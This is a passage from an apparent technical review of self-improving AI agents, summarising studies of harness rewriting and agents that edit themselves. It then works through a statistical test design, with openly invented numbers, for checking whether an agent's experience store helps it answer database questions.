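Both scores are far above the original agent's zero, but that zero again came from a formatting failure. The overlap between the two scores' intervals doesn't prove that the scores are equal. The difference is only 0.03, but a rough interval for it runs from −0.09 to +0.15, so the head start could have helped considerably or done some harm. The published test found no significant difference, but it had little chance of finding one with five pairs of runs. An exact signed-rank test on five pairs can't give a p-value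 below 0.05 unless one side wins all five.

Neither group beat the human-designed grader ProofAutoGrader, which scored 0.670. A search that began with ProofAutoGrader as its task agent reached 0.700. On the full set of problems, including those used in the search, the search raised accuracy from 0.561 to 0.601.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test. The researchers work at Weco AI, which makes one of the agents in the comparison. Their system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that improves code, for example to train a better machine-learning model. The agent sees a public score while it works on a task, but AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if it raises the average score on private data. Using private data mattered because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the current best agent on the public score.

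In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Since this grade was also used to choose the winners, the researchers tested the agents on four outside benchmarks. The table shows the scores with one standard error.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's human-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
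| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research, %) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent clearly beats its starting version on the first three benchmarks, but it clearly beats the human-designed agent only on ALE-Bench. The weather test is a single task with three runs per agent. The final agent found a good solution in every run, while the other two agents found a comparable one at most once.

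Extra computation can't explain these gains, because all agents had the same limit on cost or steps. The final agent used its budget better by keeping several approaches going instead of always refining the best one, and by reading short summaries where the starting agent read its entire history. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 to about 50 times shorter than the starting agent's. The gains on ALE-Bench also carried over to two stronger models. But all these results come from agents produced by one search. Two more searches accepted two and four rewrites, but there were no comparable outside tests of the resulting agents.

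Searches with less room for improvement have done worse. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for training, 10 for validation and 34 for testing. Rewriting the harness, or the scaffold around a model, left the average test score across three models unchanged at 63.2 percent. The search lasted only five rounds and the test set was small, so the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points.

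The same study compared rewriting the harness with retrying, with five attempts per task for each method. When the agents could run the official tests, at least one attempt succeeded on 82.0 percent of tasks with an unchanged harness and on 79.0 percent while the harness was being rewritten. The paper also reports a much larger gap, 82.0 against 69.7 percent, but 69.7 is the average for single attempts, so the two figures aren't comparable.

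*Raven* (2026) reports contrary results. With a fixed Qwen3.6-27B model, an evolved harness scored higher on held-out tasks in all seven benchmarks. Its changes addressed specific failures, such as answering too early or using up the reasoning budget. A search may help most when the original harness has faults like these.

Wang and colleagues also found large gains when an agent revised its harness while learning an unfamiliar game. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could revise its memory, and 77.5 when it could also revise its skills and tools. The corresponding scores for GPT-5.6 Terra were 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2. Much of the gain therefore came from revising skills and tools, which an agent that only stores notes can't do. Each game had its own harness, so the results are evidence of learning within a game, but they don't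 show that a revised harness works on new games.

### Records of earlier edits

Past experience could help an agent edit itself, as it can with ordinary tasks. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) tested this without using benchmark scores to guide the search. The agent reads records of earlier editing sessions, including its reasoning, failed commands and code changes. It then edits its own code, and the edited agent runs the next session. Two lines of agents develop side by side for ten generations, and each can read the other's latest record.

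The records influenced the edits. In generation 6, one line of GPT-5.6 agents built a tool for reading long records. In generation 7, that line used the tool to study the other line's record and copied a text-search tool from it. The agents later used text search on some ordinary programming tasks, but they never used the record reader on such tasks.

To measure the benefit of the records, Yang and colleagues repeated the search without them. They also ran the search with records but had the original agent make every edit. The table gives the average success rate of the two final agents on 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

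| Search | GPT-5.6 (%) | DeepSeek V4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 75.0 | 81.7 |
| Full search | 76.2 | 86.7 |
| Without past records | 74.2 | 83.8 |
| Original agent makes every edit | 74.6 | 83.8 |

Removing the records lowered the score by 2.1 points with GPT-5.6 and 2.9 with DeepSeek. Keeping the original agent as editor lowered it by 1.7 and 2.9 points, respectively. These losses amount to four to seven outcomes out of 240. If scores vary between runs about as much as Bjarnason and colleagues found for other coding agents, the standard error of each difference is about 3 points. That figure doesn't include differences between searches, and each search ran only once. The full search scored higher in all four comparisons, but each model's two comparisons use the same full search, so one lucky full search would inflate both losses.

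The results therefore fit either a useful effect of a few points or no effect. Yang and colleagues call for independent repeats of the search. Replacing the records with irrelevant ones of the same length would also show whether their content matters.

The evidence that the final agents improved is stronger. In 12 comparisons across three benchmarks and two model families, they scored an average of 4.5 points higher than the starting agent. The largest gain, 11.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, is the most likely to include luck. The search didn't use benchmark scores, so it couldn't select agents for lucky results. It cost only $6.52 with GPT-5.6 and $4.03 with DeepSeek.

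### Becoming a better improver

*Darwin Gödel Machine* relies on the argument that an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself, because editing an agent's code is a programming task. This is plausible, but *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) notes that an agent's own benchmark score can differ from how well its descendants perform. A later system described by Ren and colleagues, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore guides its search with a measure based on all of an agent's descendants.

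Researchers often test the claim as Yang and colleagues did, by freezing the improver so that the original agent makes every edit. But by the eighth generation, the original improver and the evolved one are editing different agents, and one of those agents may be easier to improve. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* concludes that freezing tests whether adaptation helps over a whole search. To compare the improvers, researchers have to give both the same agent to edit. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the comparison should use held-out scores and show how they rise with the number of tests, tokens and hours used.

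Srikanth and colleagues ran a test of this kind, which they call the ignition test. It was necessary because Weco's human-designed agent had proposed every rewrite of the evolving agent in their main experiment. In the ignition test, the best agent from the first 50 steps proposed the rewrites in three new searches, and the human-designed agent proposed them in three others. All six searches began by editing the same agent and ran for 50 steps.

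The searches driven by the evolved agent ended at an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for those driven by the human-designed agent. The evolved agent reached its final level after about 20 steps, and the human-designed agent after about 40. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that more searches would be too expensive. With three searches per side, an exact rank test would give a two-sided p-value of 0.10 even if every search on one side beat every search on the other. The final grades were also used for selection, and the researchers didn't test the resulting agents on outside benchmarks.

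The test is also limited because it compares the evolved agent with a human-designed agent. The evolved agent descends from a simpler starting agent, which was never used to run a search. It could therefore have improved greatly on that starting agent and still only tied with the human-designed one.

*Hyperagents* contains the strongest positive evidence. Zhang and colleagues let a meta agent $M$ produce up to $k$ new versions of a task agent $A$ and chose the best one, $A_k^*$, on validation problems. Their measure is the resulting gain on test problems:

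$$\text{imp@}k = S_{\text{test}}(A_k^*) - S_{\text{test}}(A)$$

The meta agent couldn't change during this test. The researchers combined original agents with agents transferred from the searches on papers and robots, and gave each combination 50 rounds on mathematics grading.

| Task agent | Meta agent | imp@50 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.000 (0.000–0.130) |
| Transferred | Original | 0.100 (0.000–0.560) |
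| Original | Transferred | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Transferred | Transferred | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

The required comparison is between the first and third rows. Both meta agents edited the same task agent for the same number of rounds, but only the transferred one improved it much. Such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The transferred meta agents had given themselves a performance tracker and a memory of which changes had worked, both of which could help on any task.

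Alternatively, they may have learned only to fix the output format. The original task agent scored zero on mathematics grading because of its output format, and it had failed in the same way on the paper task. A meta agent that had learned to fix this would produce a large gain in this test without being better at improving an agent that already works. Comparing how well the two meta agents improve a working grader, such as ProofAutoGrader, would help to separate these explanations.

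The advantage also seems to shrink with time. When the original program could edit its own meta agent and had 200 rounds, it reached 0.610, close to the transferred agents' 0.640. Starting with a transferred agent may therefore save early rounds more than it raises the final score. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that some systems have become better at producing updates in limited settings, but that no study has established that any system's improvement reliably accelerates.

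## A complete test design with worked numbers

Suppose a company sells the database agent to small shops and wants to know whether the agent's experience store is worth including. This example works through a full test with invented databases, costs and scores. The closest published precedent is the driving study by Jia and Li, who also froze each store before testing it and repeated the procedure with ten warm-up sets.

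### Fixing the claim

The company claims that after 60 practice questions about a shop's database, the agent answers new questions about that database more accurately because of what it has stored.

*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims into five levels: the same tasks again, new tasks of equal difficulty, harder versions, different tasks that need the same main ability, and tasks that need a different ability. The company's claim is at the second level. Evidence from one level can't replace evidence from another. When Xu and colleagues applied three self-improvement methods to six games, scores on new tasks of equal difficulty rose in 16 of the 18 combinations of method and game, but scores on repeated tasks fell in 8.

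### Fresh databases with hidden rules

A program generates ten shop databases. For each one, it randomly chooses which status code marks a canceled order, which tables store amounts in cents and whether totals include shipping. It can also leave some tables out for certain product categories and add misleading columns, as Asawa and colleagues did. One of their columns was an outdated average rating that covered only 30 percent of office products. The model can't have learned these rules in training, but the agent can discover them with queries, and they apply to every question about that database.

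The program has 50 question templates, such as "revenue in {month}". For each database, it randomly assigns 25 templates to testing and 25 to practice, then writes 200 test questions and 60 practice questions. The generator built by Xu and colleagues creates the held-out tasks first, then rejects any practice task that exactly matches one of them. That check would still allow "revenue in March" in practice and "revenue in April" in the test, so the company also keeps the templates separate.

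Before the main test, the company checks that its questions can reveal learning. On three pilot databases, it gives one copy of the agent a complete and correct list of the hidden rules. That copy answers 85 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 50 percent for a copy without the list. If the full list hadn't helped, no store could have helped either. Jia and Li made a similar check for a test in which the agent had to predict from a car's earlier behavior that the car would brake hard. A simple script that knew the answer passed every episode, which showed that the task was possible even though all of their agents failed every dangerous episode.

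Each of the ten databases has its own warm-up set, in random order, and the agent starts each database with an empty store. The company could instead have drawn ten warm-up sets for a single database. That would measure more precisely how much the results depend on which practice questions are drawn, but the results would apply to only one shop.

### Four conditions

| Condition | What the agent has for each test question | Tokens per question |
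|---|---|---|
| No store | The question and the database | 20,000 |
| Own store | Notes retrieved from its practice on this database | 32,500 |
| Filler | Notes about houseplants, as long as the retrieved notes | 25,000 |
| Retries | No notes, but a second attempt at 125 of the 200 questions | 32,500 |

The agent with its own store uses 25,000 tokens on each test question. It also uses 25,000 tokens on each warm-up question, including writing the notes, or 1.5 million tokens for the whole warm-up set. Spread over 200 test questions, the warm-up adds 7,500 tokens per question, for a total of 32,500. The retry control gets the same total. When its two attempts disagree, the model reads both and chooses one answer without feedback on which is right.

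The filler should match the number of tokens the agent received on each question, because texts with the same upper limit can still differ in length. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), two controls had the same limit of 2,048 tokens, but one averaged 2,004 and the other about 1,500.

The company could add a fifth condition by swapping the stores, so that the agent answers questions about one database with notes from another. *EmbodiedEvo* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind, in which an agent that writes code for robots received lessons from either related or mismatched tasks. Both conditions used the same 146 files, assigned differently, so the total amount of text was equal. For the shops, however, a swapped store would contain false rules, such as the wrong code for canceled orders. The agent might do worse with it than with no notes, so this condition can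 supplement the filler but not replace it.

### What stays fixed and when the store freezes

The model version, tools, query limit and basic prompt are the same in every condition. If the company compares several store designs, it should also follow Tang and colleagues in giving each design the same maximum number of entries, the same number of retrieved entries and the same number of update attempts.

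During practice, a checker tells the agent whether each answer was right, as an accountant might. After the 60th practice question, the software freezes the store. Besides the text of the notes, *COUNTERMEM* (2026) specifies that the usage counts for each record must not change, because they could affect which records the agent retrieves next. The test software may still count uses, but the counts must not reach the retrieval system. Wang and colleagues similarly keep test episodes in a separate log that never updates the store. The grader runs only after all the test episodes have ended.

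For every episode, the software records the random seed, the retrieved text, the queries, the answer and the number of tokens. It also records the order of the practice questions, the retrieval settings and the resources used to write notes that the system then rejected. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) acknowledges that its incomplete records of task order, seeds and retrieval settings limit how exactly anyone can reproduce its stores. Ren and colleagues also recommend reporting how much human help the agent received and how often it failed tasks it had previously solved.

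### What to write down before the first run

Rerunning an agent with a slightly different prompt costs little, so researchers can keep making changes until the result looks good. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift toward a number mentioned beforehand. Language models appeared to show strong anchoring, none or the reverse, depending on the model, prompt and analysis.

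Vaccaro proposes that researchers publish their plan before collecting data. The company's plan would include the following:

- **Setup:** the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the token limits and the number of databases.
- **Main outcome:** the percentage of test questions answered correctly.
- **Failed episodes:** the software restarts a crashed episode once, and a second crash counts as a wrong answer.
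- **Pilot history:** the company tried four sets of note-writing instructions on the pilot databases and kept one. None of those databases is in the main test.
- **Decision rule:** the company will say that the stored content helps only if the agent does better with its store than with no store and with filler, and both 95 percent intervals exclude zero. It will say that the store is also a better use of computation only if the agent beats retries by the same standard.
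- **Exploratory results:** the company will label every other comparison as exploratory.

Xue and colleagues use a similar rule, counting a gain as evidence of learning only when it exceeds what their control episodes could explain.

The plan also has to justify the number of databases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends calculating before the first run how small an effect a test can detect. If the pilot suggests that the difference between two conditions has a standard deviation of 4 points across databases, ten databases give about an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of 4 points.

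### The invented results

The table gives the percentage of test questions that the agent answered correctly.

| Database | No store | Own store | Filler | Retries | Store minus filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 61 | 49 | 53 | 12 |
| 2 | 56 | 56 | 58 | 61 | −2 |
| 3 | 46 | 53 | 44 | 42 | 9 |
| 4 | 53 | 62 | 61 | 64 | 1 |
| 5 | 51 | 59 | 52 | 52 | 7 |
| 6 | 50 | 58 | 55 | 56 | 3 |
| 7 | 43 | 53 | 47 | 50 | 6 |
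| 8 | 55 | 63 | 57 | 57 | 6 |
| 9 | 54 | 63 | 60 | 64 | 3 |
| 10 | 47 | 52 | 47 | 51 | 5 |
| **Average** | **50** | **58** | **53** | **55** | **5** |

The naive gain is 58 − 50 = 8 points. The agent gained 35 points in the pilot when it had a complete list of the rules, so the store provides a little under a quarter of the possible benefit.

To find the margin of error for the comparison with filler, the company calculates the difference for each database. The ten differences average 5 points, with a standard deviation of 4. The standard error and 95 percent interval are

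$$\text{SE} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 1.26, \qquad 5 \pm 2.26 \times 1.26 \approx 2.1 \text{ to } 7.9$$

The multiplier is 2.26 instead of the usual 1.96 because the company estimated the standard deviation from only ten values. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) takes the difference within each run and then uses the same method, with five runs per condition.

The calculation uses ten observations, not 2,000, because all 200 questions about a database share the luck of one store.

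A second test does not assume that the differences are normally distributed. If the notes and the filler were equally useful, each of the ten differences would be as likely to be negative as positive. Of the 1,024 ways to assign the signs, 6 give an average at least 5 points from zero. The p-value is therefore 6/1024, or about 0.006. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) applies this kind of test to eight pairs of runs.

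| Comparison | Average difference | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store minus no store | 8 | 4.0 | 5.1 to 10.9 |
| Store minus filler | 5 | 4.0 | 2.1 to 7.9 |
| Store minus retries | 3 | 5.0 | −0.6 to 6.6 |

Under the company's rule, the stored content helps, but the test doesn't establish that the store is a better use of computation than retries. The interval for that comparison ranges from the store being slightly worse to its being much better. If the true difference is 3 points, the company would need about 24 databases for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. It should run these as a new test, because adding databases to the old one until the interval excludes zero would make a false positive more likely.

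The size of the benefit over filler is also uncertain, since the upper end of its interval is almost four times the lower end. Jia and Li similarly say that their ten warm-up sets supported the direction of the average effect but gave only a rough idea of its size.

### Why the differences don't add up

The store beats filler by 5 points and retries by 3, and 5 + 3 happens to equal the naive gain of 8. It would be wrong to conclude that 5 points come from the content of the notes and 3 from the extra computation. Adding the two differences counts the store's score twice:

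$$(58 - 53) + (58 - 55) = 2 \times 58 - 53 - 55 = 8$$

If retries had scored 57, the sum would be 6, but the naive gain would still be 8.

Subtracting each control's effect from the 8-point gain is also wrong. Filler raised the score by 3 points and retries raised it by 5, so subtracting both leaves zero and seems to show that the notes were worthless. But the retry control uses the same number of tokens for second attempts, which the agent with the store never received, so the 5 points from retries are not part of the store's gain.

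Which comparison to use depends on the question. A shop deciding whether to turn on the store for an agent that now runs without one should weigh the 8-point difference against the extra cost. A researcher who wants to know whether the agent benefits from the content of the notes should use the 5-point difference. The 3-point difference is relevant to a developer choosing between notes and second attempts on a fixed budget.

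The answer for the developer also depends on how long the shop will use the store. Spread over 2,000 questions instead of 200, practice adds 750 tokens per question instead of 7,500. The matching retry budget would then cover second attempts at only 29 percent of questions, instead of 62.5 percent. If the benefit of retries shrinks in proportion, they would add about 2.3 points instead of 5, and the store's lead would grow to almost 6 points. If the shop needed the answers to the practice questions anyway, only the tokens used to write the notes are extra.

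### More questions or more databases

The company can use its logs to work out how to make a follow-up test more precise. Suppose that 19 percent of questions had different outcomes with the notes and with the filler. If $q$ is that share, $\delta$ the average difference and $m$ the number of questions per database, chance on individual questions contributes a standard deviation of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{q - \delta^2}{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.19 - 0.05^2}{200}} \approx 0.031$$

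or 3.1 points. The observed standard deviation was 4 points, so the remaining $\sqrt{4^2 - 3.1^2} \approx 2.6$ points come from differences between the databases and their warm-up sets. Doubling the number of questions per database would reduce the standard error from 1.26 to about 1.06. Doubling the number of databases would reduce it to 0.89, because that averages out both kinds of luck.

### Reading other patterns

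Some patterns appear only if the company runs extra tests, such as asking the practice questions again or testing copies of the store from earlier in the warm-up. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is worth testing both old and new tasks. The agents in that study learned only from failed attempts, without being told they had failed. The lessons helped the agents solve some of the tasks they had failed but rarely led to lasting gains on unseen tasks.

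Some of those repeated successes were probably luck, because the researchers had chosen tasks that each model had failed three times in a row. A further test provides better evidence because it included agents without experience. When the researchers kept only lessons that people had checked and found correct, agents solved somewhat more of the original tasks in all five combinations of model, method and benchmark. In four of the five, however, the final score on unseen tasks was no higher than without experience, because the lessons, though correct, were too closely tied to the tasks they came from.

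| Pattern | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| The agent improves on returning tasks but not on new ones. | The store holds answers or narrow fixes, as in the study by Zhao and colleagues. It may still be useful for repetitive work. |
| The agent gains in the benchmark's own order, but the gain vanishes or reverses when the tasks are shuffled. | The benefit depends on the order of practice, as Ye and colleagues found on WebArena. |
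| The store and the filler both beat no store by the same amount. | Extra text is changing the agent's general behavior. A one-sentence instruction may do the same. |
| The store beats filler but only matches retries. | The notes contain something useful, but second attempts are worth as much. |
| Scores are equal, and the agent with the store costs less. | The store saves resources, provided that the interval excludes any loss the company would mind and the cost includes building the store. |
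| The store helps with some warm-up sets and does harm with others. | The average is a poor guide for any one shop. The company should test each store before relying on it. |
| A store from another database works as well as the agent's own. | The agent has learned general habits, such as checking units, and not facts about this database. |
| The gain is larger after 20 practice questions than after 60. | Later notes are crowding out useful ones or adding errors. |
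| Even a complete list of the rules doesn't help. | The test can't show whether the agent learns. |

Two patterns can appear together. In the invented results, the store helped on most databases but made no difference on database 2, where filler and retries both did better. One database out of ten could easily do this by chance. Database 2 is still a good place to start reading the notes, but the company should label anything it finds there as exploratory.

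### A version for small budgets

The full test uses about 220 million tokens, most of which go to the 8,000 test questions in the four conditions. A company that can't afford this can leave out parts of the test, but each omission limits what it may claim.

| What the company leaves out | Tokens saved | Claim it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The filler | 50 million | The agent benefits from what the notes contain, not just from having more text. |
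| The retries | 65 million | The store is a better use of computation than second attempts. |
| The no-store agent | 40 million | The store is better than nothing. The filler might be harmful, so beating it isn't enough. |
| Nine of the ten databases | 198 million | The result holds for any store other than the one tested. |
| Random practice order | None | The store helps when users decide the order of tasks. |
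| Separate templates | None | The agent has learned more than how to answer close copies of its practice questions. |

The last two rows save no tokens, so even the smallest test should keep random order and separate templates.

For this agent, filler is the most reasonable condition to drop, because notes about houseplants can't reveal arbitrary rules. The company can still read the logs to check whether the agent applied a stored rule.

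A reduced test could use five databases, 100 test questions for each, and three conditions: no store, own store and retries. It would need about 50 million tokens, less than a quarter of what the full test uses. The tokens used for practice are spread over half as many questions, so the agent with the store uses 40,000 tokens per question. To match that, the retry control gets two full attempts at every question.

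This test can detect only large effects. Suppose that the difference between two conditions varies between databases with a standard deviation of 5 points. With five databases, the 95 percent margin of error is

$$2.78 \times \frac{5}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 6.2$$

A naive gain of 8 points would still be distinguishable from zero, with an interval of about 1.8 to 14.2. A 3-point lead over retries would have an interval of −3.2 to 9.2, which is too wide to guide a decision. If the company can afford only one database, it should treat the result as a pilot and use it to find faults in the questions, the grader and the notes before paying for a larger test.
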